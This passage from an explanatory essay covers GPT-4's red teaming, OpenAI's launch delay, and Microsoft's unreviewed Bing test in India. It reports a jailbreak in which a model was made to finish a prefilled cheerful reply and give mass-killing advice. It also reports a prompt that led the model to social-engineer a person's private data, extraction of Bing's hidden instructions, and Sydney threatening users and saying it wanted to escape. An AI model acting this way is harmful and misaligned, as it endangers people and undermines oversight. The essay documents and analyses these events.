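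Publishing the test also carried a small risk. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue goals step by step, said the system card's description of ARC's work had inspired him, according to *Managing risks of our own work*, a post by ARC's evaluation team. The team thought someone would soon have built such a program anyway, but it withheld its transcripts and some details from its next report.

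### What the testers thought of the process

Many of the testers who spoke to Murgia considered OpenAI's assessment rigorous. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap, who is queer, had tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, and it had pushed back.

Pakzad still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in the later versions, and Gollo said the model had at one point responded like a prejudiced white person. Several testers worried about the risks of letting GPT-4 use other services. Nine days after the launch, OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT do things such as book travel. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Murgia that much more robust testing was needed before AI had the power of the internet. OpenAI said it had tested the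 plug-ins before releasing them.

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, thought red teaming was too narrow because it focused on faults in the system itself. A model that never breaks its rules can still help flood a court or a newspaper with plausible text. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", in which people use a new model to build defences for the institutions it might harm, ideally before release. Futurism's *How About a Break?* quotes Ovadya's view that companies had few incentives to do red teaming, let alone to delay a release long enough for it.

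Labenz gave the most detailed criticism. He had got access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022, asked to join the red team, and spent two months on it unpaid, working about 80 hours a week. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023, he recalls that the team had about 30 members, that only half were engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. Some used GPT-4 so badly that they reported it was no better than GPT-3, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. The group may have grown after Labenz left at the end of October, which would explain why OpenAI counted more than 50.

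Late in this period, OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse all unsafe requests. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it refused. He repeated the question and added the beginning of a cheerful reply for the model to continue, and it answered. OpenAI's staff told Labenz they could not reproduce this, although it had taken only minutes to find.

Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he asked OpenAI staff whether the company had set conditions the model had to meet before launch, and that they would not say. He considered GPT-4 safe enough to release but feared that OpenAI would not be able to control later models. On the advice of friends in AI safety, he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team after another tester told the company that he was discussing the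 model with outsiders.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased model confidential, but its rules meant a worried tester could consult only the team whose work was in question. OpenAI later told Labenz that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently.

Labenz's opinion improved within weeks. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and Labenz found its safeguards much harder to break than those the red team had seen. He concluded that he had witnessed an early stage of the work. He was less pleased that one of his reports seemed to have had no effect. It included a prompt telling the model to trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, and warning that the model would go to jail if the target became suspicious. GPT-4-launch followed the prompt, as did every later version until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, which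 refused the original prompt but not a subtler one.

### Whether the tests could have stopped the launch

OpenAI did not publicly specify any test result that would have led it to postpone or cancel GPT-4's release. It may have set conditions privately, but outsiders could not check whether GPT-4 had met them. When testers found a fault, OpenAI could fix it, rely on monitoring to limit the harm, or decide that the model's benefits outweighed it. The testers could not veto the release, and OpenAI stated in the system card that their participation did not mean they endorsed its plans.

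The tests changed the model, and a sufficiently alarming result would probably have delayed its release. Even without a written rule, OpenAI would have had strong reasons not to release a model that could copy itself across the internet. A rule matters more when the result is worrying but ambiguous, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model can persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. John Burden, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, praised the detail of the system card but warned Gaulkin that internal testing can put pressure on organisations to "shove things under the rug".

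In mid-2023 Barnes was working on the kind of threshold that GPT-4's testing had lacked. Under this proposal, a developer would scale up a model more capable than GPT-4 only if evaluators had found that it could not plausibly replicate itself, or if the developer could give another convincing argument that it was safe. Evaluators would still have to judge how much help to give the model and how much further progress to allow for.

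The last test left four days before the launch, which was enough time to call it off but probably not to retrain the model and have outside experts test it again. Microsoft's Bing search engine had already been using a version of GPT-4 since February, so calling off the launch would not have kept the model from the public entirely.

Barnes thought developers should have to pass an evaluation both before building a much larger model and before releasing one, because use by a company's own staff or early customers could be almost as risky as a public launch. OpenAI had tested some earlier versions of GPT-4 during training, but most of the work described in the system card began after the model was complete. By then the weights existed, and anyone who stole them could have removed the safeguards that OpenAI spent months adding.

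## Why GPT-4's launch waited and what the wait cost

In an early version of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety work before launching the model. In a later version, it changed the figure to six months and added that some of the work had begun even earlier, on versions of the model that had not finished training.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. It launched on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, or roughly six and a half to seven and a half months. The eight-month figure is therefore too long unless it includes work done during training or counts August and March as full months. The six-month figure is slightly short, but it matches Ryan Lowe's estimate of how long OpenAI spent fine-tuning the model.

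### What OpenAI was doing in those months

Only part of the wait before GPT-4's launch can count as restraint, because a company isn't withholding a product it hasn't finished. Safety testing is the best-documented reason for the wait, but much of that work also made GPT-4 easier to sell. Kahn (2023), in a Fortune article on the launch, reports that OpenAI trained the model on extra examples of accurate answers to reduce hallucinations. Customers would have wanted fewer hallucinations even if nobody had been worried about harm.

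OpenAI could probably have sold some version of GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. It had opened the GPT-3 API in 2020 with models that weren't trained to follow instructions, whereas GPT-4-early was. Nathan Labenz was already trying GPT-4 as a customer in August, and by the standards of 2020, OpenAI could have started a private beta that month. But GPT-4-early also recommended assassinations to Labenz and refused to help find cheap cigarettes, so it was far from ready for the general public.

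Product planning also played a part. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times story reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites three people who knew OpenAI's inner workings. They said that GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November, after months of testing and fine-tuning, and that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. OpenAI roughly kept to that schedule. There is no sign that it had finished GPT-4 by the autumn and then left it unused for months.

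Computing power may have been another limit. According to OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that the company had few graphics processors to spare in late 2022. An earlier launch of a large new model would have competed for them.

Finally, OpenAI cited concern about racing. In the system card, it defined acceleration risk as the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner, and called this "one of the reasons" for its months of safety work. That is hard to check, since OpenAI could have said the same after a wait of three months or twelve. Safety testing and ordinary product work together probably explain most of the delay, but OpenAI has published nothing that would separate them. Concern about racing may have made OpenAI more willing to wait, but it is difficult to attribute any specific part of the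 delay to it.

### ChatGPT arrives first

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI told its staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. According to the New York Times story, some executives feared that rivals would upstage the company by launching chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, came out on 30 November, 13 days after the order.

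Few people at OpenAI expected much from the chatbot. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article saying that Altman and colleagues had shelved it that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, but those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Lightcap remembered the executives spending an entire meeting on whether to release the chatbot, with Altman in favour of just trying it. Altman announced it in a short thread that called it an "early demo" and "very much a research release".

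Within days more than a million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and after two months it had over 30 million users. Altman tried to keep the excitement down by calling the product "incredibly limited" and asking Greg Brockman to delete a tweet about its reaching two million users, but this made little difference. Khaleej Times lists the reactions by early February: Google had declared a "code red" and was speeding up its own AI products, the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, Anthropic was reportedly raising $300 million, and Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

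OpenAI was therefore holding back its strongest model while a weaker one set off the competition it said it feared. Waiting gave it time to address GPT-4's faults, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The delay did much less to prevent a race, because ChatGPT's popularity was enough to alarm Google. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models through the API for months without any comparable reaction. ChatGPT was different because anyone could talk to it for free and investors could see how many people wanted to.

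OpenAI also used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine GPT-4. Kahn describes this as a "data flywheel", in which a popular product supplies the data for a better one. ChatGPT's popularity also made further delay riskier, because OpenAI now had millions of users to keep and several large competitors were trying to win them.

### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI's concern about racing goes back to its 2018 Charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to measure the problem. It recruited forecasters who had done well in competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

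The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity does little when a product makes new abilities easy to use. It didn't name a launch, but Altman's low-key thread about ChatGPT is an obvious example. OpenAI didn't explain why it rejected the longer delay, which would have moved the launch to September 2023. It only reported the prediction about that delay in the document it published on launch day.

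The prediction is not very informative because OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators they used or the size of the effect they expected. Almost any delay will postpone some of the reactions to a launch, so the size of the effect matters. OpenAI would have had a strong case for waiting six months if that slowed rivals by five months, but little reason to wait if it slowed them by only a week. OpenAI called its approach to these forecasts experimental and said it was working on more reliable ones.

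OpenAI may have had a few reasons not to wait another six months. By March the race that ChatGPT had started was well under way, so holding back GPT-4 may have had less effect than the forecasters thought. A competitor might have launched a similar model first, and OpenAI would have lost a lot of sales by waiting. These reasons are guesses, and the last two are the kind of commercial reasons that acceleration risk is about.

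Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that GPT-4's safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring and the improvement over earlier models "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed". He asked, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" That is a reasonable defence of the model's safety for its users, but it doesn't address whether the launch would speed up other AI developers.

A separate OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4's international effects found that its most likely impact would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the exchange of know-how among scientists as factors that could speed up AI development. OpenAI had no control over most of these, but it did control when and how it launched GPT-4.

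OpenAI withheld technical information that would have helped its rivals. Unlike with GPT-3, it didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data, and it also kept the number of processors secret. Sutskever told Kahn that this was mainly because of competition, and that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. Such secrecy can slow a race by making a model harder to copy. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead would have kept the same secrets, so the secrecy is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

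### Whether the wait was a costly signal

CSET's October 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions* applies the idea of costly signals to companies and governments working on AI. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that a company saying "Trust me" is a problem if the company loses nothing by saying so.

CSET describes four kinds of costly signal, and GPT-4's launch had something like three of them:

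| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Closest equivalent for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | None, since OpenAI never publicly promised to wait |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Fees and staff time for outside testing |
| Installment costs | Later, as the commitment continues | Sales lost in each month of waiting |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Safety training that also improved the product |

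The paper examines the system card rather than the wait. It found that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks received the card well, but that it largely failed as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT overshadowed it. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. OpenAI had not published a comparable risk report for ChatGPT, presumably because customers were already using GPT-3.5.

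CSET contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to cause. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

The criticism of OpenAI was awkward because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board. Altman objected to the criticism, and the dispute was part of the background when the board briefly removed him that November. Toner had worked on the paper in her role at CSET, and it was written mainly for policymakers who have to judge what companies and states intend.

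The comparison is fair about ChatGPT but harder to apply to the wait itself. A signal works only if others can see it, and OpenAI did not announce that GPT-4 had finished training until the day it launched, so the wait could not have reassured Google and Anthropic in the autumn of 2022. If OpenAI had announced in September that it had a much stronger model and would test it until March, the signal would have been clearer. But the announcement might also have started the race earlier, since rivals would have known what was possible.

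Anthropic's decision to give up revenue in 2022 was good evidence of what it was willing to do then, but it did not bind the company later. A year after GPT-4's launch, Anthropic released a model that was better than GPT-4 in many ways.

### The argument for releasing gradually

OpenAI had an argument against waiting too long, which Altman set out in February 2023 in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. Developers also learn from seeing how people use each model. OpenAI described its approach to GPT-4 in similar terms, as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

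OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 gives this argument some support, because the company discovered some kinds of misuse, such as medical spam, only once people were using the service. A longer private test of GPT-4 would probably have missed some problems too. If a company holds back one model while it builds the next, the public eventually has to deal with two advances in capability at once.

The weakness of gradual release is that it slows things down only if the time between releases stays the same. ChatGPT was a gradual release in Altman's sense because it let people get used to a weaker model before a stronger one. But it also attracted the money and competition that brought later models sooner. Whether gradual release leaves society more or less time to adapt depends on which effect is larger, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked its forecasters to estimate.

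On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that developers and independent experts could agree on shared safety rules. It also asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

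The six-month delay in OpenAI's forecasts involved one company holding back a finished model, whereas the letter called on every company to stop building stronger models for six months and would have left GPT-4 on the market. A shared pause has an advantage for the companies, because none of them loses ground to the others, as a company waiting alone would. But it works only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it, and the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it.

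The signatories also quoted Altman's February essay, in which he wrote that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that this point had come. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

No major laboratory publicly adopted the pause. Some of its supporters stood to gain from one. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and would have benefited if the leading laboratories had paused. His signature was therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety, for the same reason that OpenAI's API was weak evidence of restraint. His interest didn't make the proposal wrong.

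### How much of its lead OpenAI used

The cost of the wait can be estimated by comparing it with OpenAI's lead. Suppose that the lead began when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and ended when another company released a comparable model. If $w$ is the length of the wait and $r$ is the time from GPT-4's launch to the rival's, the wait used up a share

$$s = \frac{w}{w + r}$$

of the lead.

Claude 3 is a reasonable end point. It launched on 4 March 2024, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Claude*. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes two collections of AI-written text, calls its largest version, Claude 3 Opus, "in many ways better" than GPT-4, the leading model until then. That gives $r$ = 356 days. With a wait of 195 days, the share is

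$$s = \frac{195}{195 + 356} \approx 35\%$$

and with a wait of 225 days it is 39%.

Using Google's Gemini gives almost the same result. On 4 December 2023, The Information's *AI Agenda* reported that Google had scrapped a launch planned for the next week, partly because the model had trouble with some non-English questions. Google announced Gemini two days later anyway, but did not release Ultra, the version meant to match GPT-4, until 8 February 2024. Using Ultra's release date raises the share to between 37% and 40%.

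So OpenAI spent a little over a third of its lead before it launched GPT-4. That would be a large sacrifice if all of the wait had been voluntary, but some of it was necessary to finish the product. The estimate changes a good deal with the date on which GPT-4 could first have gone on sale:

| When GPT-4 could first have gone on sale | Avoidable wait | Lead from that date | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
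| 1 August 2022 | 225 days | 581 days | 39% |
| 31 August 2022 | 195 days | 551 days | 35% |
| 30 November 2022, with ChatGPT | 104 days | 460 days | 23% |
| 1 January 2023 | 72 days | 428 days | 17% |

The lower two rows are more realistic for a public launch, because GPT-4 was still "nearly ready" in mid-November, according to The New York Times, though the upper two are possible for a small private beta.

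The calculation also assumes, probably wrongly, that rivals would have released their models on the same dates whatever OpenAI did. If GPT-4 had come out in September 2022, Google might have declared its code red then and finished Gemini sooner. In the extreme case, in which rivals started work only when they saw GPT-4 and always needed 356 days to match it, waiting would not have shortened OpenAI's lead at all. The real effect was likely somewhere between these two cases. Once ChatGPT had prompted rivals to start work, each further day of waiting was more likely to shorten OpenAI's lead.

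Other problems are smaller or harder to correct for. What counts as "comparable" depends on the task, and some rival may have matched GPT-4 earlier on particular tasks. Anthropic and Google also tested their models before release, so OpenAI was ahead of them by less time in building models than in selling them. A day of lead was also worth less money before ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry were waiting for GPT-4, so a month's delay in the autumn of 2022 cost OpenAI less in sales than one in the spring of 2023 would have. And Microsoft was using a version of GPT-4 in Bing from February 2023, so OpenAI's main partner was already earning something from the model before its official launch.

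The forecasters' extra six months would have moved the launch to 14 September 2023 and stretched the wait to at least 379 days. By the same arithmetic, if Claude 3 had still appeared the following March, OpenAI would have used up about 69% of its lead and had less than six months alone in the lead. But the forecasters expected the delay to slow OpenAI's competitors too, and the more it did, the less of its lead OpenAI would have lost by waiting.

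## GPT-4 in Bing before its launch, and the safety board's role

Microsoft received GPT-4 from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and gave the public access to it twice before its launch in March 2023, first in a test of Bing in India and then in a new version of Bing offered more widely in February. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, but Microsoft ran the Indian test without the board's approval.

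### What the board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need thorough pre-release reviews well before any law required them. They agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds had to be reviewed before its first release or use in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and included results from red teaming and outside evaluators where appropriate. The review also included a search for capabilities the developers did not yet know about. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product and any safeguards it had added.

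Microsoft's 2020 licence for GPT-3 had created a problem, since a partner that can modify a model can also release it. A joint board was a sensible response, but Microsoft's description of it omits the thresholds, its members and what would happen if either company skipped a review.

The reviews may not have been very rigorous at first. Helen Toner, the OpenAI director who co-wrote CSET's paper on costly signals, said in a deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit for The Verge, Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a clear way to test whether a model is safe. Even the board's approval would therefore have been limited evidence that GPT-4 was safe to release.

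### The complaints from India

Microsoft began testing a Bing chatbot codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020, using models earlier than GPT-4. In late 2022 it tested a version of GPT-4 there.

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. Gupta posted the chatbot's replies, which Mollman (2023) quotes in the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

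Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, though they closely resemble what American users reported three months later. The complaint's date fits the GPT-4 test, but the complaint alone can't prove that GPT-4 wrote the quoted text, because Microsoft had also used the name Sydney for older models.

Microsoft seems to have learned little from these complaints. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Trying a product on a small group first helps only if the developers hear what goes wrong. Gupta posted the complaint 76 days before the wider launch, so Microsoft had time to investigate.

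### "Sydney" in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened a preview to a limited number of people. Its problems became public within days. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a 10 February report that users had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. By 15 February Willison was writing about a conversation in which the chatbot told a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

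The best-known conversation appeared the next day. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved Roose and that he was not happily married. Roose felt "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", according to another Fortune article by Mollman (2023).

Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model and change its tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the company limited users to five turns per conversation. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The public test in India had apparently already produced the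 same behaviour, though Scott may be right that laboratory testing could not have.

Microsoft had tested Bing before launching it. Its update for the summit describes extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds of attacks on the finished chatbot. Other testers used the chatbot as ordinary customers might, to look for problems that could arise without malice. Sydney's outbursts were partly that kind of problem, and these testers either didn't find it or didn't persuade Microsoft to fix it before the preview.

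Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4.

Bing ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI had spent months making safer, even though OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with RLHF when the preview began, according to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post about the companies' relationship. Accounts disagree about how much safety training Microsoft's version had received. The difference matters when judging OpenAI's delay, because the delay protected only people who used the resulting model.

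Microsoft did not confirm which model Bing was using until 14 March, the day GPT-4 launched. It then announced that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. Many people had guessed this, but without confirmation they could not be sure that Sydney's behaviour was evidence about GPT-4.

The preview gave Microsoft and the public some of the experience that Altman's argument for gradual release depends on. Microsoft learned that long conversations caused problems, and it could limit them immediately because the model ran on its own servers. But it could have learned much of this from the Indian test, and society could not learn much about GPT-4 unless Microsoft told users what they were testing.

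### Microsoft's denial and confirmation

When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft replied that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This accurately described how the test began, but Microsoft did not mention what it had tested there in late 2022.

The claim that the later test used GPT-4 reached a wide audience in June 2024 through a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said that some employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

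Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). It drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. After it appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Shaw's denial was therefore wrong. If Madhyamam's dating is right, Microsoft let the denial stand for 22 months, though it may have conceded the point earlier.

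Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. The board may have changed its name or form. A more important question is what the early 2023 approval covered, since it came after the Indian test and could not have authorised it.

It is still unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test beforehand. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors, or if Microsoft asked for advice and then went ahead without telling OpenAI.

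### What Altman told the directors

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, could dismiss Altman and needed accurate information to oversee him. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

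According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, the New Yorker investigation gives a similar account, in which the discrepancy came to light after a director asked for documents showing the approvals. Gizmodo describes Altman's assurance as covering GPT-4 as a whole. In Hagey's version, which is probably more accurate, it covered only additions to the model, so her account doesn't contradict Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 itself passed a review before the February launch.

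Altman had also not told the directors about the Indian test. Farrow and Marantz write that he had briefed them for many hours without mentioning it, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's commentary on the investigation. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was a director from 2018 to 2023, heard about the test when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored". The passage refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", which is presumably loose wording for GPT-4, given Microsoft's confirmation.

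Zvi adds that the test had lasting effects because it helped put the character of Sydney into the text used to train later models. But the wider preview in February 2023 is a more likely source of any such effect, because far more people wrote about Sydney then than in November 2022, when there were a few complaints on a support forum.

The directors' accounts agree on the main points, but several of these directors voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had reason to justify that vote. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, KTVU reported. Oversight could have failed without deception. If he had confused one approval with three, the directors would still have believed that the safety board had cleared two features it had not.

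### GPT-4 Turbo and the trial

Apart from the dispute over the review that Microsoft skipped for the Indian test, people disputed whether Altman had tried to avoid a review at OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. According to AI Directory, she said that what he told her was false. Memos by Ilya Sutskever describe a similar conversation. Gizmodo reports that when Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

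Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a more specific accusation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, the updated model of November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion about how charities should govern themselves, not evidence that the conduct had happened.

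Murati's sworn account and the general counsel's reply are better evidence that Altman misstated the legal advice, but they do not show that he knew he was wrong or that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without any review. The model could have gone through other tests, or the board could have reviewed it after Murati objected.

OpenAI's lawyers did not focus on defending particular reviews. One of them argued on cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Altman told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that about 200 people there worked on safety and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit first. Kolter arrived after all of these events, so his testimony is better evidence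 of OpenAI's later practice than of its handling of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

McCauley testified that she and other directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, took a milder view of the Indian test, thinking that the harm was small but the precedent mattered. The complaints from India are consistent with her view of the harm, which seems to have amounted to some rude and disturbing messages. Her worry about precedent is also reasonable, because the companies could not be sure a model was harmless until they had reviewed it. If they got used to skipping reviews for models that turned out to be safe, they would be more likely to skip one for a dangerous model.

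On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether Altman had misled the directors, whether Microsoft had broken an agreement by testing GPT-4 in India, and whether GPT-4 Turbo should have gone to the safety board. Even a verdict on the merits might not have answered these questions, given what the case was about.

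### A delay that did not bind Microsoft

A delay binds only if it binds every party that holds the model. If $d_i$ is the number of days between the end of training and the day when company $i$ first lets outsiders use the model, the public waits only

$$D = \min(d_{\text{OpenAI}}, d_{\text{Microsoft}})$$

days before someone outside the two companies and their testers can use it. The shortest possible figures for GPT-4 count from 31 August 2022, the latest date on which its training could have finished:

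| Date | Days after training | Who could use GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | 84 | Some Bing users in India, if GPT-4 wrote the replies to Gupta |
| 7 February 2023 | 160 | People admitted to the Bing preview |
| 14 March 2023 | 195 | OpenAI's own customers |

By this measure, the first members of the public waited less than half as long as OpenAI's customers. But the minimum exaggerates the failure, because a small test counts the same as a full launch. Most people could not use GPT-4 until March, and developers could not build products on it. Microsoft also did not publish the weights, so it could still restrict or withdraw the chatbot.

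OpenAI had little power to enforce the delay. It had cut off Jason Rohrer's Project December for breaking its rules, but it could hardly cut off Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and owned the computers OpenAI used to train its models. OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4 from Microsoft until it had finished its own safety training, or the companies could have agreed in their contract that any public test, however small, needed written approval first.

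Altman testified in 2026 that Microsoft may commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI holds something back for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". This limit would help if OpenAI decided never to sell a dangerous model, but it might not help in a case like GPT-4's, in which both companies intended to sell the model and the disagreement was about when it was ready.

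Some critics doubted that companies would keep to such arrangements voluntarily. Semafor cites the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require. The Indian test supports Blackman only in part. Microsoft didn't wait for the safety board, even though waiting would probably have meant a delay of a few weeks and not a large financial sacrifice.

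A clear rule can also be broken by accident. By April 2024, Microsoft's researchers needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval before publishing any model, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which cites The Information. That month, a research team in Beijing published a model without the required safety testing, which it said it had "accidentally missed". Microsoft removed the model within hours.

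## Testing time and testing rules after GPT-4

GPT-4's half-year of testing before launch did not become the norm. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving some testers only a few days with a new model, and the testing periods that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were mostly a few weeks long. Written rules partly replaced delay as a form of restraint. Companies specified which test results would require them to add safeguards, and governments began asking for access to models before release.

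### Testing periods since 2024

For GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages. That was a clear improvement on GPT-4's mostly Western, English-speaking group. The testers had access from early March to late June, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so roughly six of the sixteen weeks came after the launch, partly because OpenAI was still preparing the voice features. *GPT-4o System Card*, a forum post about OpenAI's report on the model, says that OpenAI also reportedly rushed its own evaluations. It adds that the report doesn't mention fine-tuning in the tests for dangerous abilities, although OpenAI wrote in 2023 that reliably testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself would require it.

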